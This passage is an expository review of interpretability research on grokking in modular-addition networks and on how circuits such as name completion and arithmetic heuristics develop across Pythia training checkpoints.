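For 50 + 80 and the candidate 17, *a* + *b* − *c* is exactly 113. The angle 2π*k* × 113/113 is then *k* full turns, and its cosine is 1, the largest value a cosine can have. This holds for every frequency. For any other candidate, the angle is not a whole number of turns, so the cosine is below 1. The main network in the study used frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, which give these scores:

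| Candidate answer | *k* = 14 | *k* = 35 | *k* = 41 | *k* = 42 | *k* = 52 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 5.00 |
| 18 | 0.71 | −0.37 | −0.65 | −0.69 | −0.97 | −1.97 |
| 25 | 1.00 | −0.99 | 0.82 | 0.99 | −0.42 | 1.40 |

Frequency 14 alone barely separates 17 from 25, which scores 0.998 before rounding. With all five frequencies, 17 has the highest score by a wide margin. The table weights the frequencies equally, whereas the trained network weighted some more than others.

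Nanda and colleagues checked this account in several ways, and few networks have been explained as completely. A weighted sum of these cosines explained 95% of the variation in the network's output scores. Removing any one of the five key frequencies from the output made the network perform much worse, while keeping only those five lowered the loss, the measure of error used in training, by 70%.

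### Measuring progress in a network that still fails

A progress measure is a quantity computed from a model's internals that changes before the model's accuracy does. Nanda and colleagues built two from their ablations.

The restricted loss is measured with only the key frequencies kept in the network's output. It falls as the angle method becomes able to solve the task alone. The excluded loss is measured on the training sums with only the key frequencies deleted. A memorised table should be spread across all frequencies, so deleting five of them should hardly affect it. A low excluded loss therefore suggests that the network is getting its training answers from memory.

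| Phase | Epochs | Restricted loss | Excluded loss | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0–1,400 | Stays high | Falls | Stays high |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | Starts to fall | Rises | Stays high |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | Keeps falling | Levels off | Drops suddenly |

The angle method developed for about 8,000 epochs before it affected the test results. *A Toy Model of Universality* attributes the delay to noise from the memorised table, which badly disrupts the angle method until cleanup removes the noise.

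A checkpoint from late in circuit formation has low test accuracy, but it already contains much of the final mechanism alongside the table of memorized answers. Similarly, last-layer retraining showed that networks with planted shortcuts often contained a usable core feature even when they failed on conflict examples. But at epoch 1,000, earlier in training, the arithmetic network was not yet using the key frequencies, so even a perfect analysis of its answers would have described only the table.

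By the end of training, the network seems to have replaced the table rather than merely overridden it. The excluded loss, measured on the training data with the key frequencies deleted, rose during circuit formation and stayed high. If the network still held a working table, it would have got most training answers right without those frequencies.

### The hindsight objection

Nanda and colleagues could compute both losses only because they had already analyzed the trained network and found its five key frequencies. Barez and colleagues note that researchers usually derive progress measures from the completed mechanism and then apply them to earlier checkpoints.

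Someone with only the checkpoint from epoch 5,000 would face a much harder problem. There are 56 frequencies, which gives about 3.8 million ways to choose five. Ranking the frequencies by strength would shorten the search, but only for a researcher who already suspected that the network was using waves. That researcher would also have to recognise the waves as the beginnings of a general method while the network's test answers were still mostly wrong. The study shows that the mechanism was present in the weak checkpoint, but not that anyone would have found it there. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that they could not have predicted when the jump would come.

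The objection is somewhat weaker after the first successful analysis. Nanda and colleagues found broadly the same method in networks with different starting weights, different sizes and primes other than 113. A researcher examining a new run would therefore know to look for a few strong frequencies, but not which ones.

### Why the table disappears, and when it doesn't

Whether a network abandons its table depends on how much data it has. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, start from what training with weight decay minimises:

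total loss = prediction loss + *α* × ½*P*²

where *P* is the overall size of the weights and *α* is the strength of weight decay. Once every training answer is right, the network can still lower its prediction loss by becoming more confident, which means producing larger output scores. Larger scores usually require larger weights, and these raise the second term. An efficient circuit produces large scores from small weights. If the network contains two circuits that both fit the training data, training gradually strengthens the more efficient one at the other's expense. Grokking occurs when the general circuit is more efficient than the table but slower to learn.

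The general method handles extra training sums without changes, so it stays equally efficient as the dataset grows, while a table becomes less efficient because it needs a new entry for every sum. Varma and colleagues confirmed this by training some networks on random labels, which a network can only memorise. With more examples, these networks needed larger weights to reach the same scores, unlike networks using the general method.

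At some critical dataset size, the two circuits are equally efficient. Below that size the memorising circuit is more efficient, so weight decay favours it and further training does not help. Varma and colleagues predicted that even a network with perfect test accuracy would go back to memorising if it continued training on a small enough subset of the data. They observed this and called it ungrokking. Test accuracy fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero around a sharp threshold, which did not depend on the strength of weight decay, as they had also predicted. In 200 runs with between 1,500 and 2,050 training sums, slightly above the estimated threshold, at least six ended with middling test accuracy, one of them reaching 83%.

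Two networks can therefore hold the same kind of table, getting the training sums right and the test sums wrong, but develop differently with more training. A network that has trained only briefly on 3,830 sums will probably grok if training continues, while one trained on a few hundred sums will probably keep its table however long it trains. A researcher who examined only the table could not tell which network would improve, but the size of the training set would be a strong clue.

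Efficiency may also explain why weight decay removes a memorised table but did not remove the strong planted shortcuts in the experiments by Qiu and colleagues. A rule such as "red means a low digit" covers most of the training data without needing large weights, whereas a table needs additional weight for each example it stores. If so, grokking is a poor guide to what happens to shortcuts that need little weight.

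Varma and colleagues acknowledge that their theory is incomplete, because other researchers have observed grokking without weight decay. In their simplified model, the less efficient circuit doesn't always vanish. It can keep a smaller share of the output, depending on how quickly scores grow with the weights. They also expect larger models on realistic tasks to contain many circuits with a wide range of efficiencies and learning speeds, whereas the sharp jump in arithmetic requires a gap between one fast, inefficient group of circuits and one slow, efficient group.

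### Which frequencies survive

A researcher who knows that a network will use angles still has to work out which frequencies it will keep. In *Survival of the Fittest Representation*, Ding, Guo and colleagues (2024) tested whether those frequencies can be identified before training. They trained a network without attention, mostly on addition modulo 59, which allows 29 frequencies. The random initial embeddings contain all 29 at roughly similar strengths, but only three to five remain after training.

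Ding and colleagues trained 50 networks from each of ten starting embeddings, varying the other starting weights and the choice of training data. A frequency's initial strength had a correlation of 0.85 with the share of runs in which it survived. When they made one frequency much stronger than the others at the start, it almost always survived, and when they made it much weaker, it rarely did.

A frequency's initial strength did not fully determine whether it survived a given run. In one experiment, they made two frequencies strong and reduced all the others almost to zero. The strongest always survived, but the network sometimes revived one of the nearly erased frequencies instead of keeping the second strongest. They also trained a simple classifier to predict which frequencies would survive, using each one's strength and rate of change at the fourth training step. It was right 83.8% of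 the time. Unless the test contained equal numbers of survivors and non-survivors, that is at best slightly better than predicting that every frequency dies, which would be right 83% to 90% of the time because only three to five of the 29 survive.

These predictions come from the start of training, before the network has learned any mechanism to interpret. A later checkpoint should better predict which frequencies survive, because the survivors separate clearly from the others as training continues. Ding and colleagues did not measure how well a checkpoint from the middle of training predicts the survivors.

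The frequencies also depend on one another. When Ding and colleagues kept only one frequency in a trained network, the network could not do the task. With two frequencies the loss was still high, and with three it was close to zero. Networks with larger embeddings retained more frequencies. A small network's frequencies therefore don't reliably predict which frequencies a larger network will use, even if both add angles.

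### Different algorithms with the same accuracy

Two networks with perfect accuracy can also use different algorithms. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) call the method of adding angles the Clock algorithm. They found that some similar networks use another method, which they named Pizza.

A Pizza network also places numbers on a circle, but then takes the midpoint between the two inputs. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre, so the network can find the sum by identifying the line closest to the midpoint. The regions around these lines look like slices of pizza. Identifying the line requires little more than absolute values, which MLP neurons compute easily. The Clock algorithm instead has to multiply values from the two inputs, which it does with attention.

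For a single circle, the two algorithms give a candidate answer *c* these scores:

Clock: cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

Pizza: |cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2)| × cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

The extra factor in the Pizza score is close to zero when the two inputs lie on opposite sides of the circle. On an ordinary clock face, 1 is opposite 7 and 2 is opposite 8. The sums of these pairs are 8 and 10, but both midpoints fall at the centre, so the network cannot tell the pairs apart.

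A single Pizza circle is thus a heuristic, and the full network is a capable model built from several of them. When Zhong and colleagues reduced a Pizza network to its strongest circle, it got 32.8% of sums right. With three circles it got 91.4%, and the full network got 100%. Numbers opposite each other on one circle are usually not opposite on another, so the circles compensate for each other's failures.

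Zhong and colleagues tested what determines which algorithm a network learns by varying how much its attention could depend on the input. Networks tended to learn Pizza when attention was weak and Clock when it was strong. Wider networks needed stronger attention to learn Clock. Widening a network could therefore change its algorithm from Clock to Pizza while its accuracy stayed perfect, and an analysis of the narrow network would then describe the wrong algorithm for the wide one.

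Many networks used neither algorithm. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers arranged their embeddings in circles, and the share was between 6% and 12% for those with two to four layers. The others used lines or more complicated curves, which Zhong and colleagues examined only briefly. The Clock algorithm may be well known partly because it is easy to recognise.

### Measuring progress without the finished mechanism

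Researchers can avoid relying on hindsight by looking for the steps of a textbook algorithm. Naidu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks*, trained transformers on ten tasks, including binary addition and searching a network of connected points. They trained simple classifiers to read intermediate quantities, such as the digit carried between columns in addition, from the models' internal states. Several of these quantities became readable while the loss was still barely improving.

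For many of the early features, the classifiers did worse again in models trained with the most computing power. Naidu and colleagues suggest that the better models may have switched to other representations, but they did not investigate. Not every feature the classifiers could read had a clear effect on the model's loss. Removing the carry from a 16-digit addition model raised its loss from less than a billionth to 0.03, while removing one of the input digits had no clear effect. These ablations used models that already had low loss, so they do not show what the features did in the weak models where they first appeared.

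A progress measure based on the correct rule may still give almost no warning before test performance improves. Lin and Wang (2026), in *Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking*, adapted restricted and excluded loss to a task in which the network decides whether two numbers have the same parity. In four runs with plateaus of at least 5,000 epochs, the restricted loss began to fall only about 50 epochs before the test loss. The long hidden build-up in modular addition is therefore not a general feature of grokking. The jump in test accuracy was not assured either, since only 177 of the 1,000 networks they first trained on this task reached 95%.

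Lin and Wang found an earlier signal by briefly changing the weight decay and measuring how this changed the timing of the jump. Early in the plateau, the effects followed no consistent order. From roughly 4,000 epochs before the network reached 90% test accuracy, larger increases brought the jump forward more, and larger decreases delayed it more. This test requires no knowledge of the algorithm, but researchers must train many altered copies until they generalise (3,310 for one example run), so it is more useful for studying a jump afterwards than for predicting one.

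*Two Speeds of Learning* (Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues, 2026) uses a measure that requires only the correct labels. The researchers project a network's internal representations onto fewer and fewer random dimensions and record how many dimensions flat boundaries need to have an even chance of separating the classes. A lower number means the classes are easier to tell apart. Across modular addition and two other tasks, between 5% and 50% of the total improvement on test data came before grokking began. This supports the idea of gradual hidden progress without relying on a known algorithm. However, the researchers used the finished accuracy curves to decide when grokking began, and the measure does not identify the rule the network is learning.

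Signals that are easier to compute are less reliable. The weights in Nanda's network shrank during circuit formation, but *ILDR* (2026) notes that this usually happens at or after the jump. In Lin and Wang's runs, the overall size of the weights stayed within about 4% throughout the plateau. *Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions* (2026) tested a more elaborate statistic on new runs, but only five of them grokked, and how early the warning came depended on the alarm threshold.

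### A forecast made in advance

The strictest test so far is in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, where Howe (2026) fixed a forecasting rule before training the networks used to test it. The ability tested was induction, in which a model finds an earlier occurrence of the current word and predicts the word that followed it. Models do this with attention heads that depend on an earlier component, the previous-token head, which gives each position information about the word just before it.

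Howe trained 30 two-layer transformers that differed only in their random seeds. The time at which the previous-token head formed predicted the order in which the networks acquired induction, with a rank correlation of 0.977, typically 975 steps in advance (about 15% of the training time). Training loss predicted the order equally well, but only 50 steps in advance. Howe then applied the same rule, unchanged, to two new set-ups with ten networks each. The predicted interval contained the true time for all ten networks in the first set-up and nine of the ten in the second.

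Howe next tried to make the rule fail. He designed an artificial language in which knowing the previous word was useful in itself, and trained ten networks that had no way to acquire induction. The previous-token head formed in all ten, causing ten false alarms. A component of a capable model's mechanism can appear in a weak model for a different reason, so finding it there doesn't mean the rest of the mechanism will form. The false alarms stopped when Howe also required early signs of copying in the network's behaviour.

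This partly answers the hindsight objection, because Howe did not need to see the end of a run to forecast it. But he relied on earlier research into how finished models perform induction, and he acknowledges that most abilities of concern have no known precursor. On grokking networks, he also tried a label-free measure that initially seemed to give 34,200 steps of warning. It raised false alarms on fresh runs, and turned out to detect mostly his own changes to the training procedure.

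### Beyond a single operation

In modular addition, the general method develops alongside the memorized table without building on it. Harder tasks leave more room for a model to reuse what it learned early. *Assign and Add* (2026) studied a small model that had to look up the values of variables and then add them modulo 59. The model first learned to add numbers given directly. It then learned to look up the values of variables and pass them to the same adding circuit, and after a final cleanup its accuracy exceeded 99% on every test. An early checkpoint would fail on most problems with variables, but interpreting its adding circuit would correctly reveal part of the final mechanism. The measures that revealed this order again came from analyzing the finished circuit.

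It is less clear how much of this applies to ordinary training. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) reports that attempts to observe standard grokking in realistic settings had failed. A well-known example of grokking outside arithmetic, on images of handwritten digits, also looks doubtful. Chou and colleagues found that its training recipe, which multiplied the starting weights by more than four and used only 1,000 of the 60,000 available images, damaged the network's representations early on. The network's final test accuracy was about 80%, compared with nearly 98% for a standard older method, and the delayed jump in accuracy disappeared under normal training.

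Gradual build-up may be more common than grokking itself. Howe examined public checkpoints from three families of language models and found that the previous-token head always came before induction, the ability to copy repeated text. In the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo-2, the head had already formed after one billion tokens (word fragments) of training, but the model showed no induction. The next checkpoint Howe examined, at 21 billion tokens, had both.

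## Following one task through language-model training

Researchers can also use public checkpoints to follow a single task through the training of an ordinary language model. Three studies have done this with Pythia, a family of open models with 70 million to 12 billion weights. The research group EleutherAI trained them all on the same 300 billion tokens. Each training step covers about 2.1 million tokens, and every model has 154 public checkpoints.

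The three studies seem to disagree, mostly because the model was already better when some of them began examining it than when others did. Two found that the mechanism present partway through training is largely the one the finished model uses. The third found a checkpoint at which the model reliably prefers the wrong answer, partly because of components that have a different effect later.

### Arithmetic as a bag of rules

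*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) studies how language models answer prompts such as "226 − 68 =". It focuses mainly on Llama3-8B and repeats the analysis on three other models, including Pythia-6.9B. These models read any number up to some limit as a single token, so they can't directly use the digit-by-digit method taught in school.

Activation patching showed that a few attention heads copy the two numbers and the operator to the final position. MLP blocks in the second half of the network then build up the answer there. Only about 200 neurons (1.5%) in each of these blocks were needed for high faithfulness. Each neuron switches on for certain inputs and raises or lowers the scores, called logits, of particular next tokens. The token with the highest logit is the model's answer.

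Most of the important neurons follow simple rules. For example, one neuron in layer 24 responds strongly to subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, such as 226 − 68 = 158. It raises the scores of the numbers in that range, which include 158 and nearby wrong answers. Other neurons respond to a last digit or to the remainder after division by a small number. The table below combines the real range rule with two invented rules of these other types.

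| Candidate answer | Between 150 and 180 | Ends in 8 | Remainder 2 when divided by 3 | Rules in favour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 158 | Yes | Yes | Yes | 3 |
| 168 | Yes | Yes | No | 2 |
| 161 | Yes | No | Yes | 2 |
| 188 | No | Yes | Yes | 2 |

None of the three rules can do subtraction alone, but 158 is the only number that satisfies them all. The real model combines far more rules, with unequal weights, into what Nikankin and colleagues call a bag of heuristics. Similarly, several Pizza circles, each unreliable by itself, together gave perfect modular addition.

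To classify a neuron, the researchers recorded its response to every pair of numbers from 0 to 300. If the rule was supposed to promote answers directly, they multiplied each response by the amount the neuron adds to the correct answer's logit. If *k* prompts fit a rule, they took the *k* prompts with the highest values for that neuron and said that it implemented the rule if at least 60% of them fit. This matched 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operator to at least one rule. The threshold is fairly loose, since up to 40% of a neuron's strongest responses can fall outside its rule. The researchers also chose the types of rule by looking at the neurons.

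Ablation gave better evidence that the rules matter. When the researchers switched off all the neurons for one rule, accuracy on prompts that fitted the rule fell by an average of 29 percentage points from 95%. It didn't fall further because other rules still favoured the right answer. Accuracy fell less on prompts that didn't fit the rule. Switching off neurons from several rules that applied to a prompt did much more damage than switching off the same number from rules that didn't apply.

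Prompts that Llama3-8B got wrong had more matching neurons, on average, than prompts it got right, so a shortage of rules does not explain its mistakes. But together those neurons added slightly less to the correct answer's logit. A weaker model might therefore differ from a stronger one mainly in how well its rules work together, although this comparison covers only 100 prompts in one fully trained model.

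Nikankin and colleagues then examined Pythia-6.9B every 10,000 steps from step 23,000 to the end of training at step 143,000. They made three measurements:

- They checked whether each neuron that followed a rule in the final model already followed the same rule earlier. The share that did rose gradually.
- They compared the faithfulness of two circuits at each checkpoint. One contained all the heuristic neurons present at the time, and the other contained only those shared with the final model. The shared neurons accounted for 79% of the heuristics' contribution on average.
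- They switched off 25 matching neurons per layer for each prompt. This brought accuracy close to zero at every checkpoint, so no separate mechanism was producing the right answers earlier on.

In terms of the four fates, the model kept most of its important rules and added more. Interpreting one of these checkpoints would have revealed a good deal about the final model. But the 79% is an average over checkpoints, including late ones that had little time left to change. The remaining 21% came from heuristic neurons that were not in the final bag.

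### The same algorithm in different heads

Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, followed four tasks through the Pythia checkpoints.

| Task | Example prompt | What the model should prefer |
|---|---|---|
| Name completion | "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" | "Mary" over "John" |
| Pronouns | "So Paul is such a good cook, isn't" | "he" over "she" |
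| Later year | "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" | 33 or more over 32 or less |
| Verb agreement | "The keys on the cabinet" | "are" over "is" |

They extracted circuits from models with 70 million to 2.8 billion weights. An automated method estimated how much each connection affects the answer, by comparing the normal prompt with an altered one that calls for a different answer. They then looked for the smallest set of connections that gave at least 80% of the full model's performance.

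Name completion, which researchers usually call indirect object identification, is the best-studied of the four tasks. The fully trained Pythia-160M solves it in three steps. Induction heads, which detect repeated text, provide information about the second "John". A second group of heads passes this information to the end of the sentence. Name-mover heads there use the information to find "Mary" and copy that name to the output, while copy-suppression heads lower the logit of "John".

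Different heads filled these roles at different points in training. One head in layer 4 of Pythia-160M began to act as a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped at about 30 billion. The main successor head, which supplies the next item in a sequence such as the days of the week, stopped doing so towards the end of training, just as a head in the last layer started. Performance on the tasks stayed roughly steady.

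Tigges and colleagues tested whether the algorithm had changed along with the heads, though only for name completion. For each step of the algorithm they calculated

share = effect of ablating the named heads / effect of ablating everything that could feed the same target

A share of 100% would mean that the named heads fully account for that step. The shares stayed stable through training, generally above 50%, and were above 70% for the final step, where heads copy or suppress names. So the researchers could recognise the algorithm by its function at later checkpoints, even when it was no longer in the same heads. Shares of 50% to 70% leave room for other mechanisms, which this test would not identify.

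The results were similar across model sizes. Most models learned each task after about the same number of tokens, and beyond a certain size, extra weights didn't speed up learning. On name completion, the models with 410 million to 2.8 billion weights learned fastest, while those with 6.9 billion and 12 billion learned at about the pace of Pythia-160M. The three-step algorithm appeared in every size tested from 160 million to 2.8 billion weights, with small differences, such as an extra type of head for detecting repeated words that the 160M model did not use. Larger models had larger circuits, and their membership tended to fluctuate less.

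These results are encouraging for people who study small models, but they provide little evidence about weak ones. All the models except Pythia-70M ended up performing about equally well on the four tasks, so even the small Pythia-160M is capable on these tasks by the definition used here. The comparison of algorithms excluded Pythia-70M, which did not learn name completion.

Tigges and colleagues acknowledge that they chose simple tasks that small models could learn, and that harder tasks may allow a wider range of algorithms. They also studied only one model family, whose members share an architecture and training setup. The results may therefore be similar across sizes partly because all the models learned from the same text.

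### A checkpoint that prefers the wrong name

Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *Copying Before Suppression*, looked at name completion much earlier in training. They measured the difference between the logits of the two names:

logit difference = logit of the correct name − logit of the repeated name

Chance accuracy on this task is about 50%. At step 2,000, Pythia-160M gave the correct name the higher logit on only 31.7% of prompts, and the average logit difference was −0.753. By the end of training, the average was +3.790. The 410M model's accuracy was also lowest at step 2,000, at 29.3%, and the 1B model's was lowest at step 1,000, at 36.3%.

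A score this far below chance means the model is following some rule that gives the wrong answer. The model as a whole was improving at the time, as its loss on ordinary text fell from 3.73 at step 1,000 to 3.14 at step 2,000. Nine other 160M runs, with different random seeds, data orders or starting weights, also all fell below 50%, and their lowest scores averaged 27.7%.

However, the checkpoint would rarely have written the wrong name, because on 98.67% of prompts its most likely next token was neither name. On average, it gave the repeated name a probability of 2.4% and the correct name 1.2%. The researchers were studying a preference between two names in a model that had not yet learned that a name should come next.

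To find where the preference came from, they first used activation patching at the second mention of the repeated name. Across several layers, they replaced the model's state there with the state from a prompt that had "Alice" in place of the second "John". At step 2,000, this improved the logit difference from −0.753 to +0.200. In the finished model, the same patch reduced it from +3.790 to −0.333.

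The state from the "Alice" prompt contains another name, which might have affected the result. To check this, the researchers replaced the state with random numbers of the same overall size and got almost identical results. They then used random numbers to disrupt other positions in the sentence.

| Position disrupted | Change in logit difference at step 2,000 | Change at the end of training |
|---|---|---|
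| Second mention of the repeated name | +0.92 | −4.13 |
| First mention of the repeated name | +2.15 | +2.08 |
| The correct name | −3.54 | −9.06 |
| The word after the first mention | −0.82 | −4.45 |

The effect changed sign only at the second mention, where information harmed the model's preference early in training and was essential to it later. This intervention replaces everything at that position, so it cannot show which part of the information matters.

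### The heads that copy and the head that suppresses

Dahiya and Blondin next looked for the attention heads responsible for the wrong preference. They replaced the output of each head in turn and selected the 21 of Pythia-160M's 144 heads whose replacement shifted the model's preference toward the correct name. They kept this set fixed from then on and tested it on new names and sentences.

This test replaced each head's output with its average over many prompts in which no name was repeated. An average was used because the output from any single prompt could carry that prompt's name into the run, which might help the correct name merely by adding a competitor. The replacement improved the logit difference by 0.80 in the 160M model, 0.29 in the 410M model and 0.38 in the 1B model, so the heads had been making the preference worse.

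A second intervention tested whether the heads were copying the name at the position of the first "John". The researchers left the sentence unchanged and replaced only the information these heads took from that position with information from a different name. In the 160M model, the logit of "John" fell by about 2.0 and the logit of the substituted name rose by about 2.3, so the heads increase the logit of whichever name is supplied at that position.

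The researchers could fit a classifier that detected from the model's internal state whether a name had appeared before. Removing this signal lowered accuracy further, from 31.7% to as low as 23.0%. Without this causal test, they might have concluded that the signal caused the errors.

Next they asked what the recovered model had that the early checkpoint lacked. They ablated each head in the finished model, one at a time, and chose the one whose removal most weakened the correct preference. They then traced this head back through the earlier checkpoints.

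| Step | Share of the head's attention on the second mention | Direct effect on the repeated name's logit |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.1% | −0.02 |
| 2,000 | 0.9% | −0.03 |
| 3,000 | 84.9% | −1.34 |
| 5,000 | 69.2% | −4.59 |
| 143,000 | 93.4% | −6.22 |

The head was almost inactive when the model was most often wrong, and it changed sharply over the next 1,000 steps. The corresponding heads in the larger models were also nearly inactive when those models were most often wrong. The order was clearer in a retrained 160M model with more closely spaced checkpoints, where the copying heads were reliably harmful by step 1,800 but the suppressing heads were not reliably helpful until step 6,000.

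To test whether what this head learned could correct the early model, Dahiya and Blondin performed a parameter transplant. They took the weights of the suppressing head from the finished model and put them into the same head at the early checkpoint, leaving all the other weights unchanged. The early model then ran normally. They measured the result as

share of gap closed = (transplanted − early) / (finished − early)

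where each term is a logit difference. For the 160M model this is (0.849 + 0.753)/(3.790 + 0.753), or 35%.

| Model | Logit difference before | After | Accuracy after | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | −0.753 | +0.849 | 68.7% | 35% |
| Pythia-410M | −0.702 | +1.876 | 89.3% | 68% |
| Pythia-1B | −0.543 | +0.984 | 81.0% | 41% |

Transplanting eight randomly chosen heads instead closed between −5% and 11% of the gap, so maturity alone does not make transplanted weights helpful. Multiplying the early head's output by sixteen raised accuracy in the 160M model only from 31.7% to 36.3%, so the early head was not just a weaker version of the mature one.

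Someone who studied this head at step 2,000 would have had little reason to expect its later role. Yet the mature head, transplanted into the early network, reversed the preference on many prompts using only the inputs available there. The weak checkpoint must already have contained much of the information the mature head needs. The last-layer retraining experiments support the same conclusion.

### What became of the copying rule

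The finished model may still have the old rule of copying the repeated name, with the suppressing head overriding it. If this head were the only thing holding the rule back, ablating it should restore the wrong preference, but it mostly didn't. Ablation reduced the logit difference in the finished 160M model from 3.790 to 1.131, but the model still preferred the correct name on 77.7% of prompts. The 410M and 1B models still did so on 90.0% and 99.3%. Other components also support the correct answer, so this test cannot rule out that the old rule survives in a weaker form.

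The role of the copying heads changed during training. Removing them helped much less at later checkpoints, and in the released 160M model the set eventually became useful, which looks more like reuse.

One of these heads seems to appear in both studies of name completion. Dahiya and Blondin list head 6 in layer 4 of Pythia-160M among the harmful copying heads at step 2,000. Tigges and colleagues give the same layer and head number for the head that became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens, or around step 1,900. This match assumes that both papers number the heads in the same way. Copying a name can be useful or harmful, depending on whether the head attends to the right name.

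Someone who interpreted the model at step 2,000 could have correctly found that certain heads copy names, and that finding would have remained useful for a while. But if they had also predicted that a better model would prefer the repeated name, they would have been wrong within a few thousand steps.

### When each study began looking

The studies that found continuity were not designed to detect this kind of early episode.

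| Study | When its comparison begins | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Nikankin and colleagues | Step 23,000, the earliest checkpoint examined with good arithmetic performance | Prompts the model answers wrongly |
| Tigges and colleagues | Once every type of head in the final algorithm has appeared in the circuit | Heads whose removal does not hurt the correct answer |
| Dahiya and Blondin | The low point, at step 1,000 or 2,000 | Most of the long period after recovery |

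By step 23,000, Pythia had seen about 48 billion tokens and completed 16% of its training. Step 2,000 is 1.4% of the way through. If some other rule drove Pythia-6.9B's arithmetic early in training, the comparison started too late to find it.

Another problem is the use of only correctly answered prompts, though this is sensible for finding out how a model gets sums right. At a checkpoint like the one with 31.7% accuracy on names, it would discard more than two thirds of the prompts, including those that best reveal the copying rule. In Zhang and colleagues' tests on GPT-2 small, a circuit could reproduce errors very poorly even when it reproduced correct answers almost perfectly.

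The rule Tigges and colleagues used to select heads for their test of the algorithm has a similar effect. A head counted only if ablating it reduced the model's preference for the correct name. Ablating the harmful copying heads at step 2,000 increases that preference, so this rule would have excluded them.

Tigges and colleagues say that circuits from early checkpoints with poor performance are "generally not meaningful". This is reasonable for a model that is guessing, because their method looks for a circuit that gives 80% of the model's performance, and a guessing model has almost no performance to recover. But if a model is reliably wrong, something is producing the wrong answers, and researchers can study it. Tigges and colleagues also observed that performance rarely declined once a model had begun to learn a task, which is compatible with a dip before that point.

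The two studies measured continuity only after the model became competent, so they support inferences from a fairly good model to a better one. They don't show that the mechanism of a model that still fails will survive further training. On the one task where researchers looked earlier, the mechanism's effect on the answer reversed.

The early reversal is not universal. Dahiya and Blondin ran related tests on three other tasks:

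- On the later-year task, disrupting the information about the starting year helped at step 1,000 and hurt at the end, in all three models. The 410M model was already right 55.3% of the time at step 1,000, so a component can be harmful even when accuracy is above chance.
- On a factual recall task with a competing answer in the prompt, accuracy fell from 56.7% at step 512 to 8.3% at step 3,000, then recovered to 91.7%. A suppressing head that mattered in the finished model had almost no effect during the dip.
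- On verb agreement, the effect of disrupting a distracting noun was small and positive throughout, with no reversal.

They found related reversals in two GPT-2 models and in OLMo-1B, but tested the full account of copying followed by suppression only in the three main Pythia models. The suppressing head was different in the two GPT-2 runs. The order in which the mechanisms developed was more consistent than their location, much as the name-completion algorithm was more stable than the heads that carried it out.

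### Why the wrong rule might come first

Dahiya and Blondin do not know why the model learned to copy before it learned to suppress. One plausible explanation is that repeating a recent name is often right in ordinary text. If so, copying would be a shortcut in the sense used here, and the name-completion prompts would be conflict examples.

The researchers tested part of this idea with a three-symbol task. In most examples, the symbols were all different and the answer was the last one. In the rest, the last symbol repeated the first and the answer was the middle one, so *a*, *b*, *a* gives *b*. A network that always repeats the last symbol is right on the common examples and wrong on the rare ones. This is close to a planted shortcut with 2% to 10% conflict examples. In all ten runs, accuracy on the rare examples fell below chance after training began. In nine, disrupting the repeated symbol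 helped at first and hurt later. "Copying" here describes only the networks' answers, and the researchers did not show that the networks used the same kind of heads as Pythia.

In a second experiment, they trained small language models on encyclopaedia text and replaced some passages with name-completion examples. They then tested the models on names that were not in those examples.

| Share of passages replaced | Did accuracy dip and recover? | Final accuracy on new names |
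|---|---|---|
| 0% | Stayed below chance | 28.3% |
| 5% | Yes, from a low of 45.7% | 90.3% |
| 15% | Yes, from a low of 46.7% | 91.0% |
| 30% | No dip below the starting value | 75.7% |

With no added examples, the model still had the wrong preference at the end of training. With 30%, it was above chance at the first test after training began. This broadly agrees with the experiments on planted shortcuts, in which networks relied on the shortcut for less time when conflict examples were more frequent. The 30% model generalised less well to new names than the 5% and 15% models, although all three got every example with familiar names right. A model can therefore drop the wrong rule quickly without learning the rule that generalises best.

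The researchers also trained two small models on ordinary web text alone. Neither developed a strong preference for the correct name, with final logit differences of +0.141 and −0.231, compared with +3.790 in Pythia-160M. Disrupting the second mention helped at 64 of 65 checkpoints in one model and at all 46 in the other. An early rule that lasted only a few thousand steps in Pythia persisted through nearly all of these models' training.

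### How much circuit overlap proves

Claims of continuity often rest on finding the same components at two checkpoints or in two models. The usual measure is the Jaccard index, which divides the number of components that two circuits share by the number that appear in either:

*J*(*A*, *B*) = |*A* ∩ *B*| / |*A* ∪ *B*|

If two circuits have 20 components each and share 10, the index is 10/30, or 0.33. A high value is evidence of a shared mechanism only if two unrelated circuits would overlap less.

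Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, measured this for six tasks, including addition, name completion and science questions, in five models with roughly 2 to 4 billion weights. For each example, they selected the 10% of components with the highest estimated importance. A task's circuit was the set of components selected in at least half of its examples. They did this twice, first with attention heads and whole MLP blocks as the components, then with individual neurons.

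| Measurement | Heads and MLP blocks | Individual neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Median share of one example's circuit found in the task's circuit | 88.6% | 3.9% |
| Extra accuracy lost when ablating a task's own circuit instead of another task's | 0.7 points | 29.4 points |

Circuits of heads and MLP blocks were consistent across examples, but they weren't specific to a task. On average, ablating another task's circuit did about as much harm as ablating the task's own. Neuron circuits were far more specific, but few neurons recurred from one example to the next.

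This can happen in Gemma-2-2B, which has only 26 MLP blocks. The circuit for a single example has 24 components, nearly all of them MLP blocks. Any two sets of 24 blocks chosen from 26 share at least 22, so their Jaccard index is at least about 0.85 whatever the tasks are. The blocks probably do general work that most tasks need.

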